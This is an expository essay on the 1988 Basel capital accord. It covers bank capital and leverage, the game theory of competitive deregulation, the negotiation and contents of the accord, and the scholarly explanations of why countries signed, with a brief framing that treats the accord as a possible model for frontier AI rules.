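# The Basel capital accords as an escape from competitive deregulation of banks, and as a model for frontier AI safety rules

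## Bank capital, and why countries may undercut one another on it

The Basel capital accords are international agreements on how far banks may rely on borrowed money. Bank supervisors from twelve countries settled the first in 1988 in Basel, Switzerland, and two more have followed. Each accord sets a minimum for bank capital, the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and takes losses before depositors and lenders do. The supervisors wanted to make banks safer and to tighten their rules without losing business to banks from laxer countries. They feared competitive deregulation, in which countries loosen rules, or decline to tighten them, so that their own firms do not lose business to foreign rivals. Some people who work on AI policy see the same danger in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and have proposed the accords as a template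 for safety rules there.

### Capital and cash

A bank borrows most of the money it lends from depositors and from investors such as pension funds and other banks. The rest is capital, which shareholders provide by buying shares or leaving past profits in the business. The bank never has to repay capital while it stays in business, and it can skip the dividend in a bad year. Farag, Harland and Nixon call capital the bank's "own funds" in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer.

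Capital is what a bank owns minus what it owes. When a borrower defaults and the bank writes off the loan, the bank owns less but owes as much as before, so its capital falls by the amount of the loan. The fall requires no decision by a manager or supervisor, and Esho, Farag and Reynolds (2025), members of the Basel Committee's staff, stress in their lecture *Bank regulation and supervision* that it happens instantly.

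Capital is one source of a bank's money, and the bank can lend all of it. If shareholders put in another $10, the bank can make $10 more in loans. Bankers and journalists speak of banks "holding" capital, which leads people to confuse it with reserves, the part of a bank's money that it keeps as banknotes and deposits at the central bank. *The Parade of the Bankers' New Clothes Continues* (Admati and Hellwig, 2024) gives examples of this confusion. At a Senate hearing in December 2023, Tim Scott, the banking committee's senior Republican, said proposed capital rules would put money "on the sidelines", leaving fewer dollars to lend. A month later, the *New York Times* described capital as "cash-like assets".

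Cash lets a bank repay depositors who want their money before its loans come due, but it doesn't absorb losses. Admati and Hellwig give the example of a bank with $97 billion of deposits and $3 billion of capital that keeps $15 billion in cash and then loses $4 billion on its loans. The bank now has $96 billion of assets and owes $97 billion, so it is insolvent even though it still holds $15 billion in cash. If it had started with $85 billion of deposits and $15 billion of capital, the same loss would have left it with $11 billion of capital.

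Either kind of trouble can lead to the other. Depositors who suspect that a bank has lost its capital have reason to withdraw their money before others do, and a bank that must sell assets quickly to pay them may have to accept prices low enough to wipe out its remaining capital.

### Why owners prefer less of it

Two hypothetical banks each have $100 of loans that earn 5% a year, and each bank can borrow at 4%. One has $8 of capital and the other has $4.

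| | $8 of capital | $4 of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed money | $92 | $96 |
| Interest earned | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Interest paid | $3.68 | $3.84 |
| Profit | $1.32 | $1.16 |
| Profit as a share of capital | 16.5% | 29% |
| Capital after a $5 loss on loans | $3 | −$1 |

The second bank makes slightly less money, but it divides the profit over half as much capital, so each dollar its owners put in earns 29 cents instead of 16.5. If borrowers default on $5 of the loans before any interest has come in, the first bank owns $95 and owes $92, which leaves it weaker but solvent. The second bank owns $95 and owes $96, so it is insolvent.

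Borrowing magnifies losses as well as gains. If the loans earned only 3%, the owners of the first bank would lose 8.5% of their capital and those of the second 21%. A higher average return is therefore partly payment for risk, and it is not obvious that owners should want it. Under the Modigliani–Miller theorem, the mix of debt and capital would not affect a company's total cost of funding in an idealised market with no taxes or government guarantees, because shareholders and lenders would each adjust the return they required. Admati and Hellwig grant that these conditions hardly ever hold, but they use the theorem to find the sources of the owners' gain and conclude that much of it comes at other people's expense.

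Tax is one reason companies favour debt over capital. A company can deduct the interest it pays from its taxable profit, but not what it earns for shareholders. This applies in every industry, yet healthy companies outside banking rarely get less than 25% of their funding from capital, while banks typically get well under 10%.

The guarantee sets banks apart. In the example, both banks borrow at 4%, though one is far closer to failure. Lenders who stood to lose their money would charge the bank with less capital more, and a rise to only about 4.5% would bring its owners' return back down to 16.5%. Insured depositors and other lenders who expect a rescue have no reason to ask for the extra half a percentage point.

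One reason a bank with too little capital tends to stay that way is that its shareholders do not get the full benefit of adding money. New money makes the bank's existing debts safer, and because the interest rates on those debts were fixed earlier, part of the benefit goes to the creditors.

### Who else bears the loss

Owners can lose no more than they put in. If the loss in the example were $10 instead of $5, the first bank's owners would lose $8 and others would lose the remaining $2. At the second bank, the owners would lose $4 and others would lose $6.

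Those others are first depositors and lenders, and then the deposit insurer, which repays insured depositors and recovers the money through levies on surviving banks. When the levies do not cover the losses, taxpayers pay the rest. Admati and Hellwig put the cost of the American savings and loan failures of the 1980s at roughly $153 billion, of which the industry paid $29 billion and taxpayers $124 billion.

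The damage a banking crisis does to the wider economy is usually larger than the cost of the rescue. Esho and colleagues count more than 150 systemic banking crises around the world since 1970, and cite an estimate that the median crisis in rich countries cost about 35% of a year's GDP in lost output over three years. Capital may also have a cost for the economy. The economist William Cline, whom Admati and Hellwig cite but disagree with, estimated that raising capital requirements by 1% of total assets would lower long-run GDP by 0.15 percentage points. Taking both figures at face value, the increase is worth its cost if it cuts the chance of a crisis in any given year by a little under half a percentage point. This calculation is rough, but it shows why even people who think capital is costly can want banks to hold a good deal of it.

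A bank's failure hurts the banks that lent to it, including those in other countries. Farag and colleagues add that it can frighten depositors away from any bank thought to own similar loans. Bankhaus Herstatt, a West German bank, failed in 1974 after losses on currency trading, much of which it had run through a subsidiary in Luxembourg. Its failure disturbed banking and currency markets well beyond Germany.

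Governments therefore have two reasons to set a capital requirement, the minimum capital a regulator allows a bank to have. First, without regulation, bank owners ignore the losses that fall on others. Second, the safety net increases their temptation to take risks. As the political scientist Oatley explains in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, a bank can make risky loans at high interest, keep the gains if borrowers repay, and leave society with the loss if they do not. Governments are afraid to remove the safety net, so they limit the risks that banks can take under it.

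### How two regulators can undercut each other

A national regulator setting the requirement has to consider how its banks will compete with foreign ones. A bank that can run on $4 of capital where its rival needs $8 can offer cheaper loans and still satisfy its owners, so some business will move to it.

Suppose there are two countries, A and B, and each regulator chooses strict or lax rules. A country that is lax while the other is strict wins banking business worth 2, and the other loses 2. A country with lax rules also has more bank failures, which cost it 1 at home and cost its neighbour 1 through the links just described. The numbers are invented. Measured against a world where both are strict, they give these results:

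| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: +1 |
| **A is lax** | A: +1, B: −3 | A: −2, B: −2 |

A does better by being lax whether B is strict (+1 against 0) or lax (−2 against −3). The same is true for B. Each regulator, reasoning correctly, therefore chooses lax rules, and both end up at −2 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement that binds both countries to strict rules would leave both better off, although each would still be tempted to cheat.

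More generally, a country that undercuts the other wins business worth *b*, but the extra bank failures cost it *c* at home and cost the other country *s*. Going lax gains a country *b* − *c*, whatever the other does. If both go lax, the business stays where it was and each loses *c* + *s*. The dilemma exists only when *b* is larger than *c*. The spillover *s* makes mutual laxity more harmful, but a regulator who looks only at home ignores it.

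The argument therefore depends on regulators believing that the business they would win is worth more than the failures they would suffer. Admati and Hellwig think that no government should believe this. Icelandic and Irish banks competed very successfully abroad before the crisis of 2007–09, and the outcome was a disaster for both countries. In their view, a country has no more reason to copy a neighbour that lets its banks gamble than to let chemical firms pollute rivers because another country does. If they are right, *c* exceeds *b*, and a clear-headed regulator would be strict even if others were not. But they are arguing about what governments ought to want. They also warn of a race to the bottom, because they think governments do in fact fight for their own banks.

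The table leaves out other things that could matter. In it, a strict country cannot retaliate, but a real one can threaten to keep a lax country's banks out of its market. The table also assumes that customers prefer the cheaper bank to the safer one, and that strict rules at home do a neighbour no harm. Haufler and Maier (2017) dropped the last assumption. In their model, strict requirements in one country shift risks on to foreign taxpayers and reduce the total supply of credit. If regulators care equally about bank profits, taxpayers and consumers, they set higher requirements when acting alone than they would choose together. Haufler and Maier started from the fact that several countries had recently set capital rules above the international minimum, which the simple table cannot explain.

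Scholars disagree about whether banking in the 1980s fitted the table. Genschel and Plümper (1997), in *Regulatory Competition and International Cooperation*, argue that it did. Governments had been removing controls on the movement of money since the 1960s, so borrowers and lenders could take their business wherever the rules were lightest. Competition pushed banks to operate on less capital just as the danger from a single bank's failure was growing. A country that raised its requirements alone, or even held them steady, put its own banks at a disadvantage. Genschel and Plümper think competition can also raise standards, as it did when California's strict rules on car emissions led other states to tighten theirs because its market was so large. But in bank capital, they think, competition pushed standards down until supervisors agreed to stop it.

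Oatley accepts that banks under strict rules lost business to banks under lax ones, but he denies that this called for common rules. He argues that each government could still keep its own banks safe through its own regulation, and that the accord was a political response to banks that complained about foreign competition. *Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors, 1998) also traces the accord to domestic politics rather than to any failure of international markets. In the table's terms, Oatley treats *b* as more the banks' problem than the country's. His account is weaker on *s*, since a national regulator can do little about losses that come from a bank it does not supervise.

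When supervisors worked out in 1984 how to compare capital across countries, they found that Swiss banks had capital of about 7% of assets and French banks less than 2%. The gap gave Swiss bankers a reason to complain, but it also suggests that a strict country could stay strict alongside lax ones, so any pressure to lower capital had not yet brought every country down to the same level.

### The Basel Committee and its accords

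The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the accords. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set it up at the end of 1974 in response to Herstatt and other disturbances. By its own count, it has grown to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions. Its members are central banks and bank supervisors, not finance ministries or banks. Under its *Charter*, the committee decides by consensus and has no authority over any state, and its decisions "do not have legal force". Members commit to putting each standard into their national rules by an agreed date, and they may go beyond it because every standard is a minimum. As its *Policy development and implementation review* outlines, the committee relies on peer review instead of enforcement. It monitors who has adopted each standard and assesses whether the national version matches the agreed one.

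The committee has issued three accords:

- **Basel I (July 1988)** set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's assets, with assets deemed safer counting for less.
- **Basel II (June 2004)** measured risk more finely and let banks use their own statistical models to do it, if their supervisor approved.
- **Basel III (December 2010, completed in 2017)** demanded more and better capital after the financial crisis, added a minimum that ignores estimates of risk, and finally limited how far a bank's own models could lower its requirement.

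## How the 1988 accord was negotiated and what it required

### From a failed bank to a debt crisis

The Basel Committee was created after two bank failures in 1974 and only later wrote capital rules. Franklin National, a large American bank, collapsed in May. On 26 June, West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt while New York was still trading, and foreign banks that had already paid Herstatt marks that day were still waiting for their dollars. Herstatt had assets of about $900 million, and its losses eventually came to almost $500 million, according to Caesar, in *Capital-Based Regulation and U.S. Banking Reform*. In September the Group of Ten's governors decided to set up the committee, which first met in February 1975.

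The committee first considered who should supervise a bank that operated in several countries. Its Concordat of 1975 divided responsibility for foreign branches and subsidiaries between the parent bank's supervisor and the supervisor in the country where they operated. In 1978 the committee proposed that supervisors examine the accounts of a bank and its subsidiaries as if they were one firm.

Before the accord, national rules on how much capital a bank needed differed widely (Amrein 2024, *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*). Switzerland had imposed a legal minimum since the 1930s. Britain's Banking Act of 1979 required only that capital be "appropriate", and the Bank of England decided what that meant. American regulators set their first numerical minimums at the start of the 1980s.

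Supervisors in the European Economic Community used risk-weighted capital ratios before the Basel committee adopted them. In the years after 1977, a Community advisory committee designed a ratio of capital to risk assets, with weights of 0, 20 and 100%, but used it only to observe banks and set no minimum. France introduced a risk-related standard in 1979, and the Bank of England followed in 1980. Several officials sat on both the European committees and the Basel committee.

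The Latin American debt crisis of 1982 made bank capital an urgent concern. Caesar explains that the largest American banks had lent so much to the region's governments that their capital could not have absorbed the losses if they had valued the loans at market prices. In 1983 Congress wanted stricter supervision of the banks in return for a larger American contribution to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which was lending to the same governments. The International Lending Supervision Act, passed that November, required each federal bank regulator to set minimum capital ratios. Congress feared that these requirements would handicap American banks, so it told the regulators to seek convergence with other countries' standards.

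Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, took the matter to Basel in March 1984. Amrein reports that he even suggested a leverage ratio of 5%, which is capital divided by total exposures, without adjusting for risk. The central bank governors rejected the idea. The committee kept comparing national definitions of capital, and there was no agreement on a minimum for nearly three years.

### American banks complain about foreign rivals

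American supervisors meanwhile grew dissatisfied with their own ratio, which compared capital with the assets on a bank's balance sheet. Banks were doing more and more business that did not appear there, such as issuing standby letters of credit, which are promises to pay a customer's debt if the customer does not. The rules required no capital against these promises, which rose from 7.6% of total assets at the ten largest American banking groups at the end of 1981 to 11.6% in mid-1985. Banks also needed as much capital for a Treasury bond as for a loan to a struggling company, which gave them a reason to own fewer Treasury bonds.

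In January 1986 the regulators proposed a capital measure that took account of risk and included off-balance-sheet business. Most banks that commented liked the principle but objected that foreign banks would escape it. They told the regulators that the measure would hamper them in competing with banks that faced no such requirements (Lichtenstein 1988, *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence*).

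The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain, US chart regulations to ease risks in global banking*, a January 1987 news report, gives the figures behind the complaint. American banks had to keep capital of at least 6% of assets, and Japanese banks only about 2%. A company treasurer in Dubuque, Iowa, could find a competitive rate at a Japanese or Swiss bank as easily as at an American one. By then, the world's four largest banks were Japanese.

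The size of the advantage depends on how much more capital costs than debt. If each dollar of capital costs a bank seven cents a year more than a borrowed dollar, an invented but plausible figure, then an American bank needs to charge 0.28 percentage points more on a loan than a Japanese one, which is enough to lose a large corporate borrower. But the figures of 6% and 2% exaggerate the gap. Japanese banks owned shares that had risen enormously since they bought them long before. Their accounts listed the shares at the purchase price, so the 2% left out the gains, even though the banks sold shares to cover losses when they needed to.

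### Britain and the United States go first

In the autumn of 1986 the American regulators put their own proposal aside and began talks with the Bank of England, which was revising a similar system. The two sides worked outside the Basel Committee, finished in only about three months, and announced the result on 8 January 1987.

The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), the notice that accompanied the proposal, described a common definition of capital, a common set of risk weights (0, 10, 25, 50 and 100%) and a minimum ratio for all banks in both countries. The two sides had not yet chosen the level of that ratio. They also planned to give each bank a confidential minimum, which for most banks would be well above the published one. They had not finished the rules for swaps and other interest-rate and currency contracts, and published a supplement on those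 in March. The Bank said it hoped that other countries, "notably Japan", would follow.

The two countries could not give orders to a bank in Tokyo, Frankfurt or Paris, but a bank that wanted a large international business needed offices in New York and London, where American and British supervisors had a say over it. A foreign bank's subsidiary in either city would have to meet the new minimum directly. A branch has no separate capital, so a supervisor has to look at the parent bank to judge whether the branch is sound. The two countries also controlled the licences, though the notice contained no threat to shut foreign banks out.

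Countries that stayed out of the talks would also leave others to define capital. Britain and the United States did not count unrealised gains on shares, while recent Japanese guidelines for international banks counted 70% of them. If the British and American definition became the standard in the main financial centres, Japanese banks would look very weak there, and Japan could change the definition only by joining the talks. French banks were also short of capital by the committee's calculations. West Germany and France were further concerned that the European Community was drafting a solvency ratio for its members' banks when Britain, a member, had just agreed on a different one with the United States.

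Amrein calls the bilateral deal a fait accompli that greatly accelerated the negotiations in Basel. Caesar notes that it never came into effect, but she too credits it with persuading reluctant countries, including Japan. The timing supports the claim that the deal sped up the negotiations, since the committee had worked on capital for years and reached agreement within eleven months of the announcement. It is weaker evidence that Japan would otherwise have refused, because senior Japanese officials had already said they wanted stronger international banks and more cooperation between supervisors. American and British officials had also opened talks with them in late 1986, before the proposal was public.

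The two countries were not confident enough to go ahead alone, either. According to Lichtenstein, American regulators accepted that the new standards would be hard to put into practice unless Japan and the rest of Western Europe adopted them too. They published draft rules, then put off the final decision until more countries had joined.

### Twelve countries and a number

The Basel Committee took up the British and American text in April 1987 and published a draft for consultation that December, *Proposals for international convergence of capital measurement and capital standards* (1987). In that draft, ten of the twelve countries backed a minimum capital requirement of 8% of risk-weighted assets, to be met by the end of 1992. Risk-weighted assets are the sum of a bank's assets, each multiplied by a risk weight, a percentage that is lower for assets deemed safer. The other two countries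 wanted to test the framework and hear from their banks before committing to any figure.

The committee had considered figures higher than 8%. Amrein cites Drach, who found suggestions of 10% in 1985 and 9% in 1987, and Goodhart, who thinks that 8% "emerged naturally" because most banks were already between 7 and 10%. The two accounts are compatible, because the committee started with a more ambitious number and came down to one that most banks could reach. Swiss banks would have little trouble with 8%, while British and American banks needed to count some of their long-term debt as capital to meet it. The Basle Committee explained in the draft that it had preferred a target for banks to grow into over a low figure that all of them could meet at once. It gave no estimate of how large bank losses might be or how often a bank with 8% would fail.

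The six-month consultation changed the treatment of claims on foreign governments more than any other part of the draft. At the draft stage, most members wanted low risk weights for claims on a bank's own government and a 100% weight for claims on nearly all other governments. This fitted badly with European Community members' plan to treat one another's governments as domestic. A French bank could then have held West German government bonds with no capital behind them, while an American bank would have needed the full 8% for the same bonds. Two members had preferred a list of creditworthy countries, and the banks' associations in the Group of Ten overwhelmingly agreed with them.

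The committee therefore used an existing group, the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and added countries that had special lending arrangements with the IMF. It conceded in a July 1988 note for editors, *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence*, that any such distinction was arbitrary. Banks had to hold no capital against a dollar loan to the government of Turkey, an OECD member, but the full amount against the same loan to the government of Singapore, which was not a member.

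The committee also extended the lower weight for loans on owner-occupied homes to loans on rented housing, since relatively few people owned their homes in several member countries. It refused to loosen the definition of capital. The governors endorsed the final text, the Basle Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), and the committee released it in mid-July.

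### What counted as capital

The accord divided capital into two tiers. Tier 1, or core capital, consisted of shares and disclosed reserves, which were mostly past profits that the bank had kept and shown in its published accounts. Preference shares counted as tier 1 only if they were permanent and the bank never had to make up missed dividends. The committee chose these elements because they were the only kind of capital common to all the members' banking systems. At least half of a bank's required capital had to be tier 1.

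The countries accommodated one another's practices in Tier 2, or supplementary capital. The table lists the items a supervisor could allow in this tier and some of the countries where each was important.

| Tier 2 item | Limit | Important in |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves from past profits that the bank does not publish | Supervisor must accept them | Switzerland |
| Increases in the stated value of the bank's own buildings | Prudent valuation | Britain |
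| Unrealised gains on shares | 45% of the gain counts | Japan |
| General reserves against future loan losses | 1.25% of risk-weighted assets, unless members agreed on a common definition | United States |
| Hybrids of debt and shares | Must absorb losses while the bank stays open | Canada, France, West Germany, Britain, United States |
| Subordinated debt, which the bank repays only after its other creditors | Half of tier 1; original term of over five years | Britain, United States |

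A bank could not count more tier 2 capital than tier 1 capital. The Basle Committee even named acceptable hybrids from particular countries, including long-term preferred shares in Canada, *Genussscheine* in West Germany and mandatory convertible debt in the United States.

Some of these items protect depositors less well than shares do. A bank must keep paying interest on subordinated debt even when it loses money, and that debt absorbs losses only once the bank is in liquidation. The debt can therefore spare depositors and the deposit insurer a loss but can't keep the bank open. The committee acknowledged this weakness by capping such debt at half of tier 1. It also reduced the amount that counted by a fifth each year in the five years before repayment.

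The unrealised gains were the hardest point to settle with Japan, according to Caesar. A bank that had paid $1 billion for shares now worth $3 billion had a gain of $2 billion. The accord let it count $900 million of that as tier 2 capital, provided it had at least as much tier 1. Under Japan's own guidelines it could have counted $1.4 billion, and under British or American rules nothing. The committee justified the 55% discount by the tax the bank would owe if it sold the shares and by the risk that their price would fall.

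Even after the discount, the amount that counts rises and falls with share prices. If the shares in the example fall by a third, to $2 billion, the gain halves and so does the capital the bank can count, to $450 million. These gains shrink in a crash, when the bank is more likely to need them. The committee rejected a similar request to count hidden gains on bank buildings, and allowed only increases that a bank had formally entered in its accounts.

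One member objected to the whole second tier because it thought an international definition of capital should include only core capital. The committee recorded the objection in a footnote without naming the country. The objection had already appeared in the December draft. The member still signed in July, but told the others it would keep pressing them to reconsider.

### What each asset counted for

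The committee gave three reasons for preferring risk weights to the simpler ratio Volcker had suggested. Weights allowed a fairer comparison between countries whose banks did different kinds of business, made it easier to include off-balance-sheet items, and did not discourage banks from holding safe, liquid assets. The committee used only five weights and admitted that they rested on "broad-brush judgements".

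| Weight | Main assets |
|---|---|
| 0% | Cash; claims on OECD governments and central banks; claims on other governments in their own currency, if the bank also borrowed in that currency |
| 10% | No fixed category; available to national supervisors for some public-sector claims |
| 20% | Claims on OECD banks; claims of up to a year on other banks; claims on the main development banks; claims on local authorities and similar bodies in other OECD countries |
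| 50% | Loans fully secured by a mortgage on a home that the borrower lives in or lets |
| 100% | Loans to companies and other private borrowers; claims of over a year on banks outside the OECD; foreign-currency claims on governments outside it; buildings, equipment and everything else |

The weights did not depend on credit ratings, so a loan to the strongest company in a country had the same weight as a loan to a company close to failure. The committee warned that banks should not use the weights to set their prices.

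Consider a bank with $220 million of assets, all of them in the accord's standard categories.

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD government bonds | $40m | 0% | $0 |
| Claims on OECD banks | $30m | 20% | $6m |
| Home mortgages | $50m | 50% | $25m |
| Loans to companies | $100m | 100% | $100m |
| **Total** | **$220m** | | **$131m** |

The bank needs capital of 8% of $131 million, which is $10.48 million. At least $5.24 million of it must be tier 1, and up to $2.62 million can be subordinated debt. If the bank sells $10 million of its government bonds and lends the money to companies, it needs another $800,000 of capital. If it instead makes the same loans with money from maturing mortgages, it needs only another $400,000.

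The bank's required capital is 4.8% of its total assets, slightly below the 5% that the governors had rejected in 1984. Its minimum tier 1 capital is only 2.4% of total assets. A 3.5% loss on its mortgages and company loans would use up all of that minimum, leaving the bank to rely on its supplementary capital. The 8% requirement can therefore sound stricter than it was, especially to someone who thinks it means 8% of total assets.

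### Promises that are not yet loans

The committee added a step for off-balance-sheet business. A bank first multiplies the amount it has promised by a conversion factor, which converts it to an equivalent loan amount, and then applies the customer's risk weight. The factor is 100% for a guarantee of someone's debts, 50% for a bond that pays out if a contractor fails to do a job, and 20% for short-term trade credit backed by the goods in transit.

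A promise to lend in future had a factor of 50% if its original term was longer than a year, and zero if the term was a year or less or the bank could cancel the promise unconditionally at any time. If the bank in the example promises a company a $10 million credit line for three years, the line counts as a $5 million loan and requires $400,000 of capital before the company borrows anything, while a one-year line requires none.

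Swaps needed different treatment because the sum stated in the contract is much larger than what a bank can lose. In an interest-rate swap, two parties exchange interest payments on a notional sum that neither hands over. If one defaults, the other loses only the cost of replacing the contract. Most members wanted banks to calculate this cost at market prices and add a margin for future changes. For a swap on $100 million with three years left and a replacement cost of $2 million, the margin is 0.5% of the notional sum, so the swap counts as a loan of $2.5 million. The committee capped the customer's weight at 50% for these contracts, reasoning that the parties to them tended to be highly creditworthy. At that weight, the bank needs $100,000 of capital, or 0.1% of the notional sum.

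A few supervisors thought this method too elaborate for an otherwise simple system, so the committee let them use fixed percentages of the notional amount instead.

### Where countries could differ

The accord let any country demand more, and it also left several choices to national supervisors. A supervisor could leave out any item in tier 2. It could give its country's local authorities a risk weight of 0, 10, 20 or 50%. It could either weight a bank's shares in other banks at 100% or require the bank to deduct them from its capital, which stops two banks from appearing stronger by buying each other's shares.

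The accord dealt mainly with credit risk, the risk that a borrower fails to pay, but a bond from a safe government can still lose value when interest rates rise. Members could not agree on how to measure that risk, so the committee let supervisors give government bonds either a zero weight or a low one, such as 10%.

The Basle Committee expected such choices to have a "negligible" effect on banks' overall ratios. This holds for government bonds in the worked example, where a 10% weight raises the bank's risk-weighted assets to $135 million and lowers its capital ratio from 8% to 7.8%. Mortgages could have a larger effect. In their version of the December draft, American supervisors had planned to count home loans in full, because house prices in parts of the United States had fallen sharply when local industries did badly. That would have lowered the same bank's ratio to 6.7%. Another member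 thought the accord was too strict on property and wanted to extend the 50% weight to other mortgages, provided the loan was no more than 60% of a cautious valuation. The committee put that view in a footnote too.

### The timetable

Banks had four and a half years to comply. At first there was no formal minimum, though supervisors expected banks that were short of capital not to let it fall further, and some countries thought 5% a reasonable first goal for the weakest. An interim minimum of 7.25% applied from the end of 1990, and the full 8% from the end of 1992. In the meantime the definition of capital was looser. At the start, supplementary items could make up to a quarter of a bank's core capital, and supervisors could let banks count subordinated debt without limit and delay deducting goodwill, the part of the price paid for another company that exceeds the value of its identifiable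 assets.

The committee wrote the accord for banks with significant international business and left each country to implement it through its own legal process. The Federal Reserve adopted the ratios in March 1989, and the European Community put most of the accord into two directives the same year. In both the United States and the Community, the rules covered domestic banks as well as international ones.

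## Why the accord was reached: a shared problem, or American and British pressure

Scholars mostly agree on what happened between 1982 and 1988 but disagree about why twelve countries signed. Some think the countries had a problem that none could solve alone. Others think the United States had a problem with its own banks and made foreign banks, above all Japanese ones, bear part of the burden of solving it. Two other accounts stress the pull of New York and London as financial centres and the pressures that regulators face at home. The reason they signed affects how long such an agreement is likely to last. Countries that share a problem each have some reason to keep the agreement, but if it rests on one country's market power, it depends on that country's continued interest.

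### Safe banks and competitive banks

Richard Dale described the shared problem before the accord existed. In *The Regulation of International Banking* (1986), he warned that multinational banking was outgrowing the national authorities that supervised it, and he saw "an inbuilt tendency towards competitive deregulation". Lichtenstein quotes the phrase and follows Dale in tracing the tendency to conflicting aims within each government. Every industrial country wanted sound multinational banks, because those banks ran the international payments system, but each also wanted its own banks to earn more than their foreign competitors.

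*Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein 1989), an early scholarly account of the accord, is named for the same conflict. Bankers had invented so many new instruments since the early 1970s that national rules were no longer enough to track how safe a global bank was. Governments had reason to work together on this, but they also wanted financial business and often deregulated to give their banks a cost advantage.

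Central bankers gave much the same explanation. Alexandre Lamfalussy ran the Bank for International Settlements, the central banks' bank in Basel, which hosts the committee. He argued that authorities who set capital requirements separately would set them too low for the risks their banks were taking, and that banks would move to wherever the requirements were lowest. The Bank of England's *Financial regulation* (1992) describes a "natural tendency" for competition to drive capital standards down. Chester Feldberg of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York told a 1989 conference that supervisors who acted alone could have put their banks at a severe disadvantage and driven some business offshore (Feldberg 1990, *The supervisory implications of financial globalization*).

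Some evidence suggests that customers could move to foreign-owned banks. In 1986, these banks made 39% of bank loans in Britain to private borrowers outside banking, and 27% of such loans in sterling. The Bank of England's *International Financial Regulation and Stability*, a 2002 speech, gives these figures and describes the fear that competition would further erode bank capital, which had been declining for a century. Lamfalussy and Feldberg worked for institutions that had helped produce the accord, so they had a motive to present it as a public service, though Dale had no such motive in 1986.

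Lichtenstein thought the draft of December 1987 corrected the tendency that Dale had described. A year earlier, the committee had published a paper on off-balance-sheet business that was meant only to "encourage" a coordinated response. Now the central banks of twelve countries had agreed on detailed common standards, which in her view left "no room for competitive laxity in capital requirements". She was writing in March 1988, before any country had applied the rules. The final text still left some room for such laxity, because one supervisor could count items as tier 2 capital that another excluded.

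The shared-problem view also has to explain how the countries reached an agreement. If each gains by undercutting the others, wanting to cooperate isn't enough, and Kapstein himself writes that competitive deregulation undermines attempts to do so. He attributes the agreement to three causes. Market changes made the old rules less useful to everyone. Supervisors came to share an understanding of the risks, which he calls consensual knowledge. The United States and Britain also used their power to lead. Kapstein therefore supports the shared-problem view only in part, since he doubts that a common interest would have produced the agreement without two powerful countries behind it.

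### When common rules leave everyone better off

Since the crisis of 2007–09, economists have built formal models in which regulators have a reason to cooperate even if their banks don't compete for customers. In these models, a bank that is short of capital sells assets in a fire sale, which lowers the price of similar assets held by other banks, including banks abroad. Those banks then lose capital and may have to sell assets too. Strict rules in one country reduce forced sales, which protects banks both there and abroad.

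A small example shows why separate regulators do too little. Country A chooses a level of strictness *x* and country B a level *y*. Strictness in either country makes both safer, so A's benefit is *v*(*x* + *y*), where *v* measures how much A cares about avoiding a crisis. Strictness costs A *x*²/2 in more expensive credit and lost profits, so each further step costs more than the one before. Acting alone, A tightens until another step would cost more than it benefits A, which happens at *x* = *v*. Neither country takes into account the equal protection that its strictness gives the other.

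The table compares separate rules with the common level that gives the highest combined result. All the numbers are invented.

| | Strictness when separate | Result when separate | Common strictness | Result with common rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both countries have *v* = 1** | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 1.5, B: 1.5 | 2 | A: 2, B: 2 |
| **A has *v* = 1, B has *v* = 0.5** | A: 1, B: 0.5 | A: 1, B: 0.625 | 1.5 | A: 1.875, B: 0.375 |

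Two identical countries that agree on a common standard double their strictness, and both gain. If B cares only half as much as A about a crisis, the common level is too strict for B, and it does better outside the agreement. Even if B could choose the common level, it would choose 1 and get 0.5, less than the 0.625 it gets by setting its own rules and benefiting from A's stricter ones. In this example, B would accept a common level only if it cared at least two-thirds as much as A does. Regulators acting separately set standards too low, but they will agree on common ones only if their countries are similar enough.

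A gains 0.875 from the common level and B loses only 0.25, so A could pay B to join. Governments seldom pay one another for bank regulation, but they can make concessions in the rules. The tier 2 items that mattered to particular countries in 1988 may have been such concessions, since they reduced what Japan or West Germany would lose by signing.

Whether a country gains from joining an accord depends on the size of its banking sector as well as its taste for regulation. A regulator that has already found its best level of strictness normally loses almost nothing by going slightly further, so a small joint increase should benefit everyone. The exception is a country with a small banking sector and so little wish to regulate that, left to itself, it would impose nothing. Even a slight increase is a real loss for that country, and its banks are too few to have much effect on the chance of a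 world crisis. It gains from joining only because the other members then tighten a little further on its account. Suppose it loses 3 by joining, and the extra tightening by each other member is worth 0.5 to it. With four other members it would lose 1 overall, and with ten it would gain 2. The small countries may therefore all stay out because the others are staying out, while still benefiting from whatever safety the large ones provide.

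These models offer an answer to Admati and Hellwig's objection that no sensible government should want the business that lax rules attract. In a fire-sale model, a government that agrees with them can still regulate too little, because it ignores the losses that stricter rules would prevent abroad. If strict rules instead harm neighbouring countries, as in Haufler and Maier's model, governments regulate too much. Neither kind of model can show by itself what motivated supervisors in 1988.

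### Making foreign rivals share the cost

Oatley thinks national regulation would have been enough. Countries did need to settle who would supervise and insure a bank that operated in several of them, but they could do that by dividing responsibility, as in the Concordat of 1975. This deals well with the problem of a bank that no one supervises, but less well with fire sales, because a supervisor with clear responsibility for its own banks still has little reason to consider the losses they cause elsewhere.

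Oatley traces the motive to a 1983 bargain in which Congress tied more money for the IMF to higher capital requirements for American banks. The nine largest of these banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil alone. The IMF wanted to increase its resources by 47%, including $8.4 billion from the United States. It would lend the money to debtor governments, which would use it to pay the banks, in effect passing part of the banks' bad debt to the public. Linking the higher requirements to an international agreement would let legislators tighten the rules and still answer the banks' complaints about Japanese competition.

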